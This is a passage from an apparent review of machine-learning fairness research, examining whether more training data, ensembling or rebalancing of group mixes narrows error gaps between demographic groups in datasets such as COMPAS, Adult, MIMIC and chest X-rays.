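Gaps also varied widely between individual models. Cooper and colleagues trained 100,100 logistic regressions on COMPAS, 1,001 for each of 100 splits. Some made more errors on white defendants and others on non-white defendants, though non-white defendants more often received false positives. Part of this spread comes from the changing test sets. A researcher who trains a handful of models could still report a gap in either direction, or credit an adjustment method with an improvement that was due to chance.

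They then reduced variance by voting. In the simple version, the 101 models vote, and the system makes a prediction only if self-consistency is at least 0.75, which requires at least 87 models to agree. With random forests on COMPAS, this left more than half of the defendants without a prediction. In the second version, each voter is the majority vote of up to 51 models, which makes the voters more stable. The table gives the random forests' error rates before and after this double voting.

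| Task and groups | Single models, average | After double voting | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, non-white / white | 36.9% / 35.9% | 32.3% / 30.2% | 1.0 to 2.1 |
| Old census income, women / men | 9.0% / 21.2% | 6.6% / 17.3% | 12.2 to 10.7 |
| New census employment, women / men | 24.0% / 19.2% | 20.5% / 15.0% | 4.8 to 5.5 |
| New York mortgages, non-white / white | 20.7% / 17.4% | 14.9% / 12.2% | 3.3 to 2.7 |
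| Texas mortgages, Hispanic / non-Hispanic | 17.3% / 14.0% | 10.5% / 8.3% | 3.3 to 2.2 |

Errors fell for every group, partly because the system no longer predicted for the hardest cases. The gaps between groups changed much less, and two of the five widened. Most of the 12-point gap in the old census data remained, so variance explains little of it.

The simple version nearly halved that gap, to 6.5 points, but it withheld predictions for 28% of men and 11% of women. The system would have been wrong about nearly 40% of the people it skipped, and someone still has to decide about them.

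Cooper and colleagues conclude that most of these benchmarks are close to fair once variance is accounted for, before any adjustment. Their figures support this for overall error rates on COMPAS, but not for false positive and false negative rates. In their tables, those two rates add up to each group's error rate, so they must be shares of the whole group. The usual definitions instead divide false positives by the number of actual negatives, and false negatives by the number of actual positives.

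Converting the COMPAS figures for random forests gives false positive rates of 35% for non-white and 26% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 39% and 51%. After double voting, the false positive rates are 30% and 17%, and the false negative rates are 34% and 51%. The gap in false positive rates grew from 9 to 13 points, and the gap in false negative rates grew from 12 to 17. Chouldechova's formula would lead one to expect this, since the groups have different base rates and averaging models does not change them.

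### Averaging models without new data

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) reported that this averaging helped minority groups most. In most of its experiments, however, the groups were the image classes that the networks recognised best and worst, not groups of people.

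Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, trained 1,000 networks on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays. On 15 tasks, they compared ensembles of ten networks with their average member, both overall and across groups defined by age, sex and race. Averaging improved overall performance on every task, but its effect on the gaps between groups varied. When the task was predicting whether a person was over 40, averaging raised accuracy by 2.2 points but widened the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 1.7 points, because men's rate fell and women's stayed the same. When the task was predicting sex, averaging narrowed the gap between younger and older people by 0.7 points.

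Averaging the networks' predictions can help only where the networks disagree, so a group gains more if they disagree more about its members. Schweighofer and colleagues confirmed this with pictures of shirts and T-shirts. Each example in one group showed the same picture twice, and each example in the other showed two different pictures of the same kind of garment. Networks could rely on either picture in the second group, so they disagreed more there. Averaging improved predictions for that group and made no significant difference to the first, so the gap between them widened although neither group was worse off.

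They closed the additional gap with the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues. An ensemble's probabilities are better calibrated than a single network's, so the choice of threshold matters more. In the age task, the adjusted ensemble's gap was no larger than its average member's, and the ensemble kept its higher accuracy. This remedy requires knowing each person's group, which an image does not record, as *OxEnsemble* (2025) points out. Earlier studies had shown only that ensembles sometimes improve fairness, and *OxEnsemble* also offers a theoretical account of when they do.

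An ensemble of this kind does not show how much new records would help. Jiménez and colleagues distinguish variance caused by the training procedure, such as the random starting point, from variance caused by the sample of data. Networks trained on the same records vary only in the first way, and that variation can remain even with unlimited data. They may disagree little even if training on another sample would change the model a great deal. Bootstrap samples vary the data as well, but they are drawn from the existing records, so they cannot show what a larger set would add.

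## Experiments that enlarge the training set from the same population

To find out what more records would do, researchers usually train models on random subsets of a large dataset, using subsets of increasing size. They test each model on records outside its subset and plot each group's error against the number of training records. Because the subsets all come from the same dataset, the population, variables, labels and mix of groups stay the same on average, so any trend in the curves is an effect of size alone.

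The curve from this design also ends at the size of the dataset, and anything beyond that is a projection. If doctors overlooked a disease in the full records, the subsets contain the same error. A group that makes up 2% of the records makes up about 2% of each subset. Next year's patients may also differ from those on file. Trials at the same size share many records. Two random draws of 20,000 from a set of 32,561 have about 61% of their records in common, so the models are more alike than models trained on fresh samples would be, and the spread between trials understates the uncertainty.

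Chen and colleagues used this method on three datasets. Based on the results, they claim that data collection is "often a means to reduce discrimination without sacrificing accuracy."

### Income

Chen and colleagues predicted incomes above $50,000 from the census records in the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark in fairness research. The dataset describes 32,561 people from a 1994 US survey by twelve variables, such as education, age and marital status. The researchers trained random forests on subsets of different sizes and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

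When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap in false negative rates between women and men shrank by 40%. False negatives and false positives both became rarer, so accuracy improved as well. This is the study's most direct evidence that more data can reduce unfairness without reducing accuracy. A developer with 1,000 records who could get 10,000 would have little reason to give up accuracy for a smaller gap.

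The gap shrank by 40%, and both training sets were smaller than the dataset the researchers already had. *Making ML systems less biased*, an article on MIT CSAIL's own website, misreports this result as mistakes becoming 40% less frequent if the dataset were ten times larger.

The next table compares the gaps of the model trained on 80% of the data with those that the fitted power laws predict for unlimited data.

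| | Men | Women | Gap now (points) | Projected gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 38.8% | 44.8% | 6.0 | about 4 |
| False positive rate | 11.1% | 3.3% | 7.8 | about 8 |

Training on unlimited records would reduce the gap in false negative rates by about 2 percentage points but would not reduce the gap in false positive rates. Base rates explain most of that second gap, because 30% of the men in the dataset and 10% of the women earn more than $50,000. Chouldechova's formula implies that if a model missed the same share of high earners in both groups and was right equally often when it predicted a high income, its false positive rate would be almost four times as high for men as for women. The measured rate is a little over three times as high for men.

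The projected 4 points are also uncertain. Only about 1,100 women in the dataset earn more than $50,000, so even a test on all of them would estimate their false negative rate with a margin of error of about 3 points. Chen and colleagues also chose the random forest's settings only once, using the whole dataset. Settings that suit 26,000 records may work poorly for 1,000, which would inflate the errors at small training sizes and perhaps the 40% as well.

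The noise estimates suggest that adding more records of the same kind would not close the gap in overall error. The nearest-neighbour method put the noise between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. If these ranges are right, noise accounts for at least 3 percentage points of the gap. The error rates in the table imply that the model was wrong about roughly 19% of men and 7% of women, which is the top of each range, so anything from almost none to about half of each group's error could be reducible. The ranges are doubtful, however, because the Bhattacharyya bound contradicts the one for men.

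### Hospital deaths

MIMIC-III is a public database of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Chen and colleagues used the notes that staff wrote in the first 48 hours of a stay to predict which of 25,879 adults would die in the hospital. Their model was a logistic regression on the 10,000 most frequent words.

The error measure is a generalised zero-one loss, the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. A survivor with a predicted 30% risk of death adds 0.3 of an error. Under this measure, some groups are harder to predict simply because more of their members die. A model that gave everyone in a group the group's death rate p as their risk would have a loss of 2p(1 − p), which the fourth column shows. The last column gives the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions among cancer patients.

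| Group | Patients | Died | Loss from death rate alone | Error, cancer patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,377 | 13.4% | 0.23 | 18.5% |
| Other | 3,761 | 18.4% | 0.30 | 30.2% |
| Black | 2,327 | 10.9% | 0.19 | 25.4% |
| Hispanic | 832 | 10.3% | 0.18 | 12.3% |
| Asian | 583 | 14.2% | 0.24 | 21.6% |

The trained model had its highest loss on patients in the Other group and its lowest on Hispanic patients, the same two extremes as in the fourth column. A shortage of records cannot explain that ranking, because Hispanic patients are only 3% of the dataset and Other is the second-largest group. Death rates do not fully explain the differences in loss either, because Black and Hispanic patients die at similar rates, yet the model's losses for them were very different.

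Chen and colleagues plotted learning curves for training sets of up to about 15,000 patients. As the training set grew, the loss fell in all five groups and seemed to level off, but only some of the ten gaps between pairs of groups narrowed.

They then sorted the notes into 50 topics by vocabulary to find the kinds of patients for whom error rates differed most between groups. Among patients whose notes mention words such as "metastatic" and "tumor", the error rate ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across the five groups, compared with about 0.05 to 0.20 among cardiac patients. When they trained on more records, the error among cancer patients did not fall in every group. They judged that more examples would not help and recommended collecting lab results and fuller patient histories instead.

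That advice fits the theory, but the cancer figures probably overstate the differences. Cancer was one of the five most unequal topics out of 50, and among that many topics some will look unequal by chance, especially when one group has 583 patients and another 832. Groups this small also make it hard to tell a flat learning curve from a slowly falling one.

### Book ratings

The last dataset contains 13,244 reviews from Goodreads, a book review site, of books by its 100 most popular authors. The model predicts a review's star rating from its text, and the groups are male and female authors. Books by men account for 82% of the reviews. A random forest trained on 80% of the reviews had a mean squared error of 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors. The ratings have a variance of about 1.0, so a model that always predicted the average rating would have done much worse for both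 groups.

When Chen and colleagues enlarged the training set without changing the mix, the error fell for both groups but the gap between them remained. The fitted power laws, however, have almost equal floors, 0.0011 for male authors and 0.0013 for female authors. They infer that the gap comes more from bias and variance than from noise, and could in principle close. But floors this low would mean that the words of a review determine its rating almost exactly. People who write similar reviews often give different ratings, so the extrapolated floors are probably wrong, as they were on their artificial data.

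A further experiment used linear regression and kept 1,939 reviews of books by men in the training set, while raising the number of reviews of books by women from about 190 to 1,939. The error for female authors fell far below the error for male authors. The gap must have closed before the numbers were equal, then reopened with male authors worse off.

This is the basis for their suggestion that targeted collection might eliminate the gap, but the design does not account for accuracy, and they report no overall error for this test. They trained on fewer than a quarter of the roughly 8,700 male-author reviews left after setting aside a fifth of the data for testing. With the full data, the overall error was about 0.82 × 0.224 + 0.18 × 0.358 = 0.25. To match it, the balanced model would need an error of no more than 0.30 for male authors even if its predictions for female authors were perfect.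 Their learning curves show that error rises when male- and female-author reviews are removed together, so the balanced model may well have been less accurate overall.

By the end of the test, the linear model was trained on all 1,939 female-author reviews in the training data, and the random forest trained on the full data had about as many. Yet the linear model's error for female authors was far lower than the random forest's best result. The improvement must come from the change of model, the removal of male-author reviews, or both. It would be surprising if removing those reviews helped, since Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that training a separate model for each group raised the error for both groups, because each model had less data.

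In the test, adding reviews of books by women lowered the error for female authors. The dataset had no more of these reviews to add, so the test could not show whether adding several thousand new ones to all the existing reviews would both close the gap and improve accuracy.

### Later tests

The income result may partly reflect peculiarities of the Adult dataset. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the data to its source and rebuilt it with exact incomes. The $50,000 threshold was at the 76th percentile of American incomes in 1994, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A model can be right about most members of those groups by predicting a low income, so a standard logistic regression is 92.7% accurate for women and 85% accurate overall. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold, the size of the gaps between groups changed substantially.

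They also built a much larger dataset from a 2018 census survey and trained gradient-boosted trees on both datasets. The table compares the models' results for white and Black people.

| | 1994 survey | 2018 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| High earners missed, white | 42.0% | 33.5% |
| High earners missed, Black | 53.5% | 48.3% |
| Gap (points) | 11.5 | 14.8 |

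The model missed fewer high earners in both groups, but the improvement was larger for white people, so the gap widened. Ding and colleagues conclude that larger datasets do not necessarily reduce disparities. They contrast census data with tasks such as face recognition, where a perfect model is possible in principle and enough representative images would push every group's error towards zero. Age, education and occupation do not fully determine income, so some error will remain, and error rates will generally differ between groups with different base rates.

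The argument is sound, but the table does not isolate the effect of training set size. It compares two surveys taken 24 years apart, and incomes above $50,000 were much more common in 2018. Always predicting a low income would be right for about 76% of the older records and 63% of the newer ones, which explains why accuracy fell. The models were also small, with five trees of at most five levels each. Such a model has little variance left after training on 50,000 records, so another 1.5 million could hardly improve it. A better test would train a more flexible model on the 2018 survey, once on 50,000 records and once on all 1.6 million.

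Accuracy went down in the table, so the study does not show that group disparities can worsen with more training data while overall accuracy improves. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) nonetheless cites it as evidence that this may happen.

Zhang and Harman (2021), in *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, also report that enlarging the training set did not improve fairness, and that it could worsen it when the variables were insufficient. One would expect this if the groups differ in how much error remains however much data is added, and the better-served group still has more error that additional data can remove.

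Evidence from smaller datasets gives more support for collecting more records. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, trained models to recognise depression from tweets on two datasets, of 950 and 2,800 people. More training data improved the models overall, and they judged that it would help close the gaps between groups. But the models still did worse for people of colour when the groups were the same size, so a shortage of examples was only part of the problem.

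The race labels came from a classifier that was about 82% accurate in its own tests, though Aguirre and colleagues kept only the people it labeled with the most confidence. Any remaining errors probably mixed the groups and made the gap look smaller than it was. The smaller dataset's training set also contained no Hispanic men. In the MIT CSAIL article, Chen warned that drawing more people from the same population often leaves the same groups under-represented.

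### Doubling the records at one hospital

The most recent test comes from a team that includes the lead author of the 2018 study. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, mainly studied the effect of adding records from other sources to a hospital's training data. As a control, they also doubled the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 records from the same source. Across 12 American hospitals, this generally improved accuracy both overall and within racial groups. One exception was a hospital where accuracy rose overall and for white patients but sometimes fell markedly for Black patients and those in the Other group, even when the new records came from the hospital itself.

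They repeated the 2018 experiment on MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital. The model again predicted deaths, but from diagnoses, procedures and lab measurements instead of notes. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the extra records came from the same type of admission.

| | Elective admissions | Emergency admissions |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.1 | +0.8 |
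| Other | +0.6 | +2.0 |
| Black | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| Hispanic | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Asian | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Everyone | 0.0 | +0.1 |

(They also give figures for urgent admissions, but the dataset has only 746 such patients, too few to supply 2,000 training records.)

Among emergency patients, accuracy fell by 1 point for Black patients and rose by 0.8 points for white patients, a relative loss that the overall figure hides. These changes are too small to show that more data from the right population harmed a group. A test set of 400 emergency patients includes about 40 Black patients, so a drop of 1 point is less than half a patient per test. The emergency figures are also inconsistent, because the group changes weighted by group size give an overall gain of about 0.7 points, while Tan and colleagues report 0.1.

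If a group's accuracy is near 90%, measuring it to within 1 point takes about 3,500 test patients, but the dataset has only 2,155 Black emergency patients in all. Comparing two models on the same patients takes fewer patients, depending on how often the models disagree, but still far more than 40.

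## Experiments that change the group mix of the training data

When a dataset grows but its group mix stays the same, a model may become more accurate on one group because of that group's new records or because of the other groups'. To separate the two effects, researchers keep the total number of records fixed and vary each group's share, so each record added from one group replaces one from another. They train a model on each mix and compare the groups' errors.

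If women's error is the same whether women supply 10% or 90% of 10,000 training records, then a woman's record improves the model's predictions for women no more than a man's record does. A larger total could still lower everyone's error. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, one part of a group's error shrinks as the group's own records increase, and another shrinks as the total increases. Changing the mix while holding the total fixed affects only the first part.

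### Five datasets and a pilot sample

Rolf and colleagues ran this design on five datasets, moving each group's share between 0 and 100% and repeating each mix ten times.

| Task | Groups | Training records |
|---|---|---|
| Does the thing in the picture move by air or on land? | Animals, vehicles | 10,000 |
| Is a skin lesion malignant? | Patients aged 55 and over, younger patients | 4,092 |
| What rating goes with a book review? | History, fantasy | 50,000 |
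| Will an online student earn a certificate? | Secondary education or less, more than secondary | 3,897 |
| Does a person earn more than $50,000? | Women, men | 10,771 |

Overall error hardly changed across the middle range of mixes, while the errors of the separate groups often changed a lot. Overall error rose sharply only near the ends of the range, for instance when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the pictures, or when older patients supplied less than 20% of the skin images. Pan and colleagues also found in their calculations that overall error hardly changed across the middle. A developer can therefore choose, from many mixes with about the same overall accuracy, one that serves the worse-off group better.

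Rolf and colleagues also tried two ways of giving more weight to a small group's existing records. Importance sampling draws those records more often during training, and group distributionally robust optimisation (GDRO) minimises the error of whichever group has the highest. Both helped most when one group supplied almost no records, with GDRO helping more, and their advantage over ordinary training shrank at the best mixes. Weighting had little effect on the random forests that predicted incomes and certificates, and it made the book-rating model worse. Much of the benefit of reweighting therefore seems to come from compensating for a poor mix, and improving the mix itself worked better.

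The fitted formula captured the main trends once Rolf and colleagues let the exponents differ between groups. For the animal pictures, nearly all the improvement came from the group's own records. The exponent was 0.47, so doubling the number of animal pictures would cut the part of the group's error that depends on that number by 28%. For women in the income data, the exponent was 0.018, so doubling the number of women would cut the corresponding part by about 1%. In the income, certificate and book data, the total number of records mattered more than the number from any one group. The estimated floor for women's error in the income data was zero, but with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

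Rolf and colleagues then tested whether a small pilot sample could guide the collection of a larger training set. They drew 2,500 book reviews from each genre, fitted the formula, and calculated the mix that would minimise the higher of the two genres' predicted errors. They drew new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews with that mix, with an equal mix, and with the genres' natural proportions. The calculated mix gave the lowest average error for the worse-served genre at every size, and its overall error was no higher than with the other mixes. The two genres' errors were still not quite equal.

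A developer would hope for this result, but the recommendations varied widely between trials. For a new set of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% across the ten pilot samples. For 40,000 reviews, it ranged from 0.002% to 82%. A real developer has only one pilot sample, so the recommended mix for a collection eight times its size can be very poor.

### Women and men in medical images

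In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiment of this kind on people. They trained neural networks on sets of chest X-rays in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images came from women, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The X-rays came from the NIH dataset, which has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients and labels for 14 diseases that software extracted from radiologists' reports. Both sexes had the same number of images of each disease, so differences in how common each disease was could not explain the results.

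Larrazabal and colleagues measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Models trained only on men did consistently worse on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. Even when the minority sex made up a quarter of the training images, its average AUC across the diseases was significantly lower than with an equal mix. They found the same tendency with three network designs and in a second dataset, CheXpert.

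Larrazabal and colleagues also found, more importantly for data collection, that a model trained on an equal mix did about as well for each sex as one trained only on that sex. Replacing half the images in an all-female training set with men's therefore reduced performance for women only slightly and improved it greatly for men. They attributed the losses at the most imbalanced mixes to structural differences between male and female images, and recommended diverse datasets.

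Three years later, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the same two datasets with a different sampling method. Some patients in the NIH data have up to 184 images, so a few people can dominate training. Weng and colleagues took one image per patient, preferring an image that showed the disease, and let disease rates differ between the sexes as they do in reality. They trained models on data with 0, 50 and 100% women and tested them on equal numbers of men and women.

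In most combinations of disease and dataset, the model did not consistently do better on whichever sex supplied most of the training images, so the mix alone did not cause the gap. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in the NIH data, men had the higher AUC at every mix, even when all the training images came from women. In CheXpert, women had the higher AUC for the same disease.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Weng and colleagues confirm that the sex mix of the training data affects performance for each sex, strongly for some diseases, but they reject the idea that it fully explains the gap between the sexes. A model can predict best for women when it trains on women and still predict worse for them than for men.

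One proposed explanation for the remaining gap is anatomy. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (Ferrante and Echeveste, 2024) describes the argument that the shadow of the breast can hide the lower parts of the lungs, which makes women's X-rays harder to read even for radiologists. Weng and colleagues tested this by cutting the lower two fifths off every image. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained.

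They also trained pneumothorax models on each dataset and tested them on both. Large gaps appeared only when they tested on the NIH images, whichever dataset they had trained on, which suggests that something in the NIH test records causes the gaps. Wrong labels are one possible cause. Performance improved considerably when Weng and colleagues preferred images labelled with a disease, which suggests that many images labelled "no finding" do show disease. If wrong test labels cause the gaps, changing the training mix cannot remove them.

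Čevora, Glocker and Bai (*Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, 2024) studied a different task, outlining the kidneys, liver and pancreas on abdominal scans. Their data covered 1,582 patients from two public datasets, TotalSegmentator and AMOS. Within each dataset, they trained one model only on women and another on the same number of men. They scored the overlap between each model's outline and the human one, and expressed differences in this score as a percentage of its average.

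In the TotalSegmentator dataset, models trained on women scored about 6% lower on men's kidneys than models trained on men. Models trained on men had no such loss on women's kidneys. In the AMOS dataset, models trained only on men outlined women's left kidneys better than models trained on women did, with 1.25% higher overlap and about three quarters less boundary error on one measure.

Čevora and colleagues suggest that the men's scans were more varied. In TotalSegmentator, the standard deviation of kidney volume was 80 millilitres for men and 69 for women. A model trained on a wide range of kidneys can handle a narrower range, but the reverse is harder. So a dataset with equal numbers of men and women may be less useful than it appears, because variety in sex is only a rough guide to variety in anatomy.

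The evidence for this explanation is weak. It is a correlation across a handful of training sets, and the comparisons by sex and age involved 64 significance tests, of which about three would come out significant by chance if there were no real differences. However, the advantage for the left kidney recurs. Models trained on patients over 70 also outlined the left kidneys of patients under 50 better in both datasets.

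### When one group is harder to predict

An equal mix is the natural target only if the groups are equally hard to predict. Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, varied the difficulty by generating artificial male and female patients and flipping the labels of 0 to 50% of the women. At each level, they trained models on mixes ranging from all men to all women. The equal mix was best when no labels were flipped. The more labels they flipped, the higher the best share of women. The mix with the smallest gap between the groups also had the highest overall accuracy.

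This result can be reconciled with the theory that more records cannot reduce noise, because the labels appear to have been flipped only in the training data. In one case, models trained with 40% of the women's labels flipped were right about three quarters of the time for both groups. If the women's test labels had been flipped at the same rate, no model could have been right about them more than 60% of the time. As long as fewer than half of the training labels are wrong, most still give the right answer, and a model can learn it from enough records. Flipping labels therefore raised the variance for women, which extra records reduce. If the women's true outcomes had been harder to predict from the variables, extra records could have reduced the error only to the level set by noise.

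Claucich and colleagues also tested real images, defining the harder group as the one with lower accuracy under an equal mix. In CheXpert, where the task was to detect lung opacity, women were slightly harder to predict and the best mix was 60% women. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair and men were harder to predict. Compared with an equal mix, a mix of 80% men narrowed the gap by 3.4 points and raised overall accuracy by 0.45%.

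That gain in accuracy is small, and picking the best of several mixes after seeing the results makes that mix look better than it is. Claucich and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of difficulty may mislead, because less varied records can also make a group do worse under an equal mix.

The best mix also depends on whether the developer uses a single network or an ensemble. When women made up 60% of the CheXpert training data, a single network was less accurate for women than for men. Averaging three networks almost closed the gap, and with more networks accuracy was higher for women.

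Extra records from a group can reduce its bias as well as its variance, but they often increase another group's error. In the earlier example of a single coefficient shared by a red group (best value 1) and a blue group (best value 3), raising the blue share of a large dataset from 50% to 80% moves the fitted coefficient from 2 to 2.6. The blue group's avoidable error falls from 1 to 0.16, and the red group's rises from 1 to 2.56. The red group's error would rise in the same way if the developer kept all the red records and only added blue ones.

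The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains why even flexible models can do worse on small groups. If measurements relate to outcomes in similar ways across groups, a small group need not do worse. If the relationship differs, a modern network could learn each group's pattern, but complexity penalties and the usual training methods pull it towards the majority's pattern. A better model for the small group would then help that group without making results worse for the large one.

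### When the outcome is more common in one group

The experiments so far changed how many people came from each group. Developers often also equalise the outcomes within each group, so that, for example, the same proportion of men and women in the training set are ill. This is called joint balancing, and it is meant to stop a model from using group membership, or something that reveals it, to predict the outcome.

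Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) show in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that joint balancing can fail, and that its success depends on what causes what. They built tasks in which they knew the causes. In one, models had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above five, and a patch of coloured noise usually matched the answer. In another, models had to predict whether readers had found an Amazon review helpful, after the researchers had altered common words in a way that correlated with helpfulness. They then tested the models on data in which the added clue had no link with the answer. The worst-off group is the combination of clue and answer with the lowest accuracy.

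| Task and training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy without the link | Worst-off group without the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour linked to answer | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, jointly balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Reviews, only answers balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits, a further clue, jointly balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
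| Digits, mixed clue, jointly balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well for the plain digits. The digit determines the shape of the strokes and the colour doesn't affect them, so once balancing had removed the link between colour and answer, only the strokes were useful. Diagnosis from an X-ray can have the same structure, because the disease produces the signs in the image.

In the review task the direction is reversed, because the text influences whether readers find it helpful. Balancing then distorts the data. In an invented loan example, two groups have the same incomes, but group B's members have less secure jobs, so fewer of them repay. To equalise repayment rates, the lender keeps most of B's repayers and drops many of its defaulters. Repayers tend to have higher incomes, so group B is richer in the balanced data than in reality, and group A is poorer. The balanced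 data contain a link between group and income that doesn't exist among real borrowers.

The distortion also interferes with other remedies. A penalty that makes predictions independent of group would have been harmless in the original loan data, because incomes were equal across groups, but in the balanced data it makes the model discard some of the information income provides about repayment. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed this with the reviews, where models trained with the penalty were generally more accurate when the training data was the original set than when it was balanced.

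The last two rows of the table show cases where balancing left a clue to the answer in the data. In one, Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross whose position was linked to the answer, and balancing on colour alone did not remove that link. In the other, the colour depended on the answer and the group factor together, so it still predicted the answer after balancing. When that link disappeared, the model was wrong about every member of one group.

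They then turned to hair colour in CelebA, where about half of the women and 7% of the men are blond. Training on 4,096 photographs balanced by sex and hair colour, instead of the original mix, raised overall accuracy on a balanced test set from 79.1% to 83.9%, and accuracy for the worst-off combination from 31.4% to 67.4%. A wide gap remained, which Schrouff and colleagues suspect is due to another trait that correlates with blond hair. Claucich and colleagues, who also started from photographs balanced this way, attributed the remaining gap to difficulty. Neither study rules out the other's explanation.

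Collecting data on more people from group B at random avoids the distortion in the loan example, because it doesn't change the relationship between income and repayment within the group. Selecting people by both group and outcome changes that relationship. It also changes each group's apparent base rate, so the model's predicted risks may be too high for one group and too low for the other.

### Predicting which groups gain

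A larger share of the training data helps some groups and not others, and a developer would like to know in advance which ones it will help. Anissa Alloula and colleagues looked for a way to predict this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, using four datasets: coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays from the MIMIC database, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They first trained a network on a random part of each dataset. They then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further, on 11 sets of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. They repeated this for 5 to 11 different ways of dividing each real dataset into two groups, and fine-tuned nine models per mix.

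For each division, they fitted a straight line to the group's balanced accuracy against its share of the records. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that balanced accuracy is about 14 points higher when the group supplies all the records than when it supplies none. The table gives some of the slopes in points, averaged over the two groups.

| Dataset and division | All layers retrained | Only the last layer retrained |
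|---|---|---|
| X-rays, by sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X-rays, by race | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| X-rays, frontal or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| X-rays, portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Skin photographs, by sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Skin photographs, by source of the image | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Comments, mention of race or not | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Comments, mention of sexual orientation or not | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Random halves, all three datasets | −1.0 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 0.1 |

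The random halves show how much results vary by chance. Compared with that variation, the share of women made no detectable difference to the X-ray models but a clear difference to the skin models. This may be partly because the skin models had 3,184 fine-tuning images, while the X-ray models had 22,353. In a further test with fewer X-rays, the slopes were slightly steeper, as expected if a group's own records mainly reduce variance.

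Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for why performance improves more for some groups than others as their share of the training data grows: the group was rare in the original data, the first model did badly on it, or positive and negative cases were unevenly represented in it. None consistently predicted the size of the improvement. For example, X-rays that show a support device, such as a tube, made up less than a quarter of the data, but performance on them hardly improved as their share grew.

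A group's rarity did not significantly predict its gain in any of the three real datasets. Groups with lower starting accuracy gained more in the X-rays and the comments, and uneven outcomes were a strong predictor in the comments. None of the three factors predicted gains in the skin photographs. Developers therefore can't always expect the largest gain from adding records for the worst-served group.

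Their own explanation is the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer computes the prediction from that list. If ill women and ill men have similar representations, and healthy women and healthy men do too, a last layer that has learned to tell ill men from healthy men will also work for women. If the representations differ by sex, the last layer needs examples of women.

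They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They compare ill people with ill people and healthy people with healthy people, so that a difference in disease rates does not affect the distance.

Their theorem concerns two models with the same fixed representation, whose last layers learned from datasets that differ only in the group mix. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for each outcome, then

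change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy,

where accuracy means balanced accuracy. The proof is short. A last layer divides the space of representations into a region where it predicts "ill" and one where it predicts "healthy". Because each group's distribution is within ε of everyone's, each group's accuracy is within ε of the overall accuracy. That is true of both models, which gives 2ε, and the overall accuracies may themselves differ. With ε = 0.05 and overall accuracies of 80% and 79%, a group's accuracy can differ by at most 11 points.

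The theorem guarantees that the group mix matters little when the groups are barely separated, but it does not show that the mix matters much when they are widely separated. Two groups within ε of each other also cannot differ by more than ε in balanced accuracy under any last layer, so the guarantee is strongest for groups with only a small accuracy gap.

The measured distances also aren't exactly the ε in the theorem. Alloula and colleagues compare the groups on each number in the representation separately, then average the results. Two groups can match on every number but differ in how the numbers combine, so the true distance can be larger than the estimate. In small samples, however, the estimate tends to be too high. Even random halves of the skin photographs had distances above 0.25, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for that dataset.

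The experiments give stronger evidence than the bound. In the digits experiment, where the network had to tell even numbers from odd, the representations of digits below five and digits above five were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits. The share of low or high digits mattered, but the share of each colour did not. The usual explanations could not have predicted this, because both divisions had equal group sizes, outcomes and starting accuracy. In the three real datasets, divisions with greater separation had steeper slopes. The correlations, between 0.33 and 0.93, persisted when the team retrained the whole network or trained it from scratch, although the theorem does not cover those cases.

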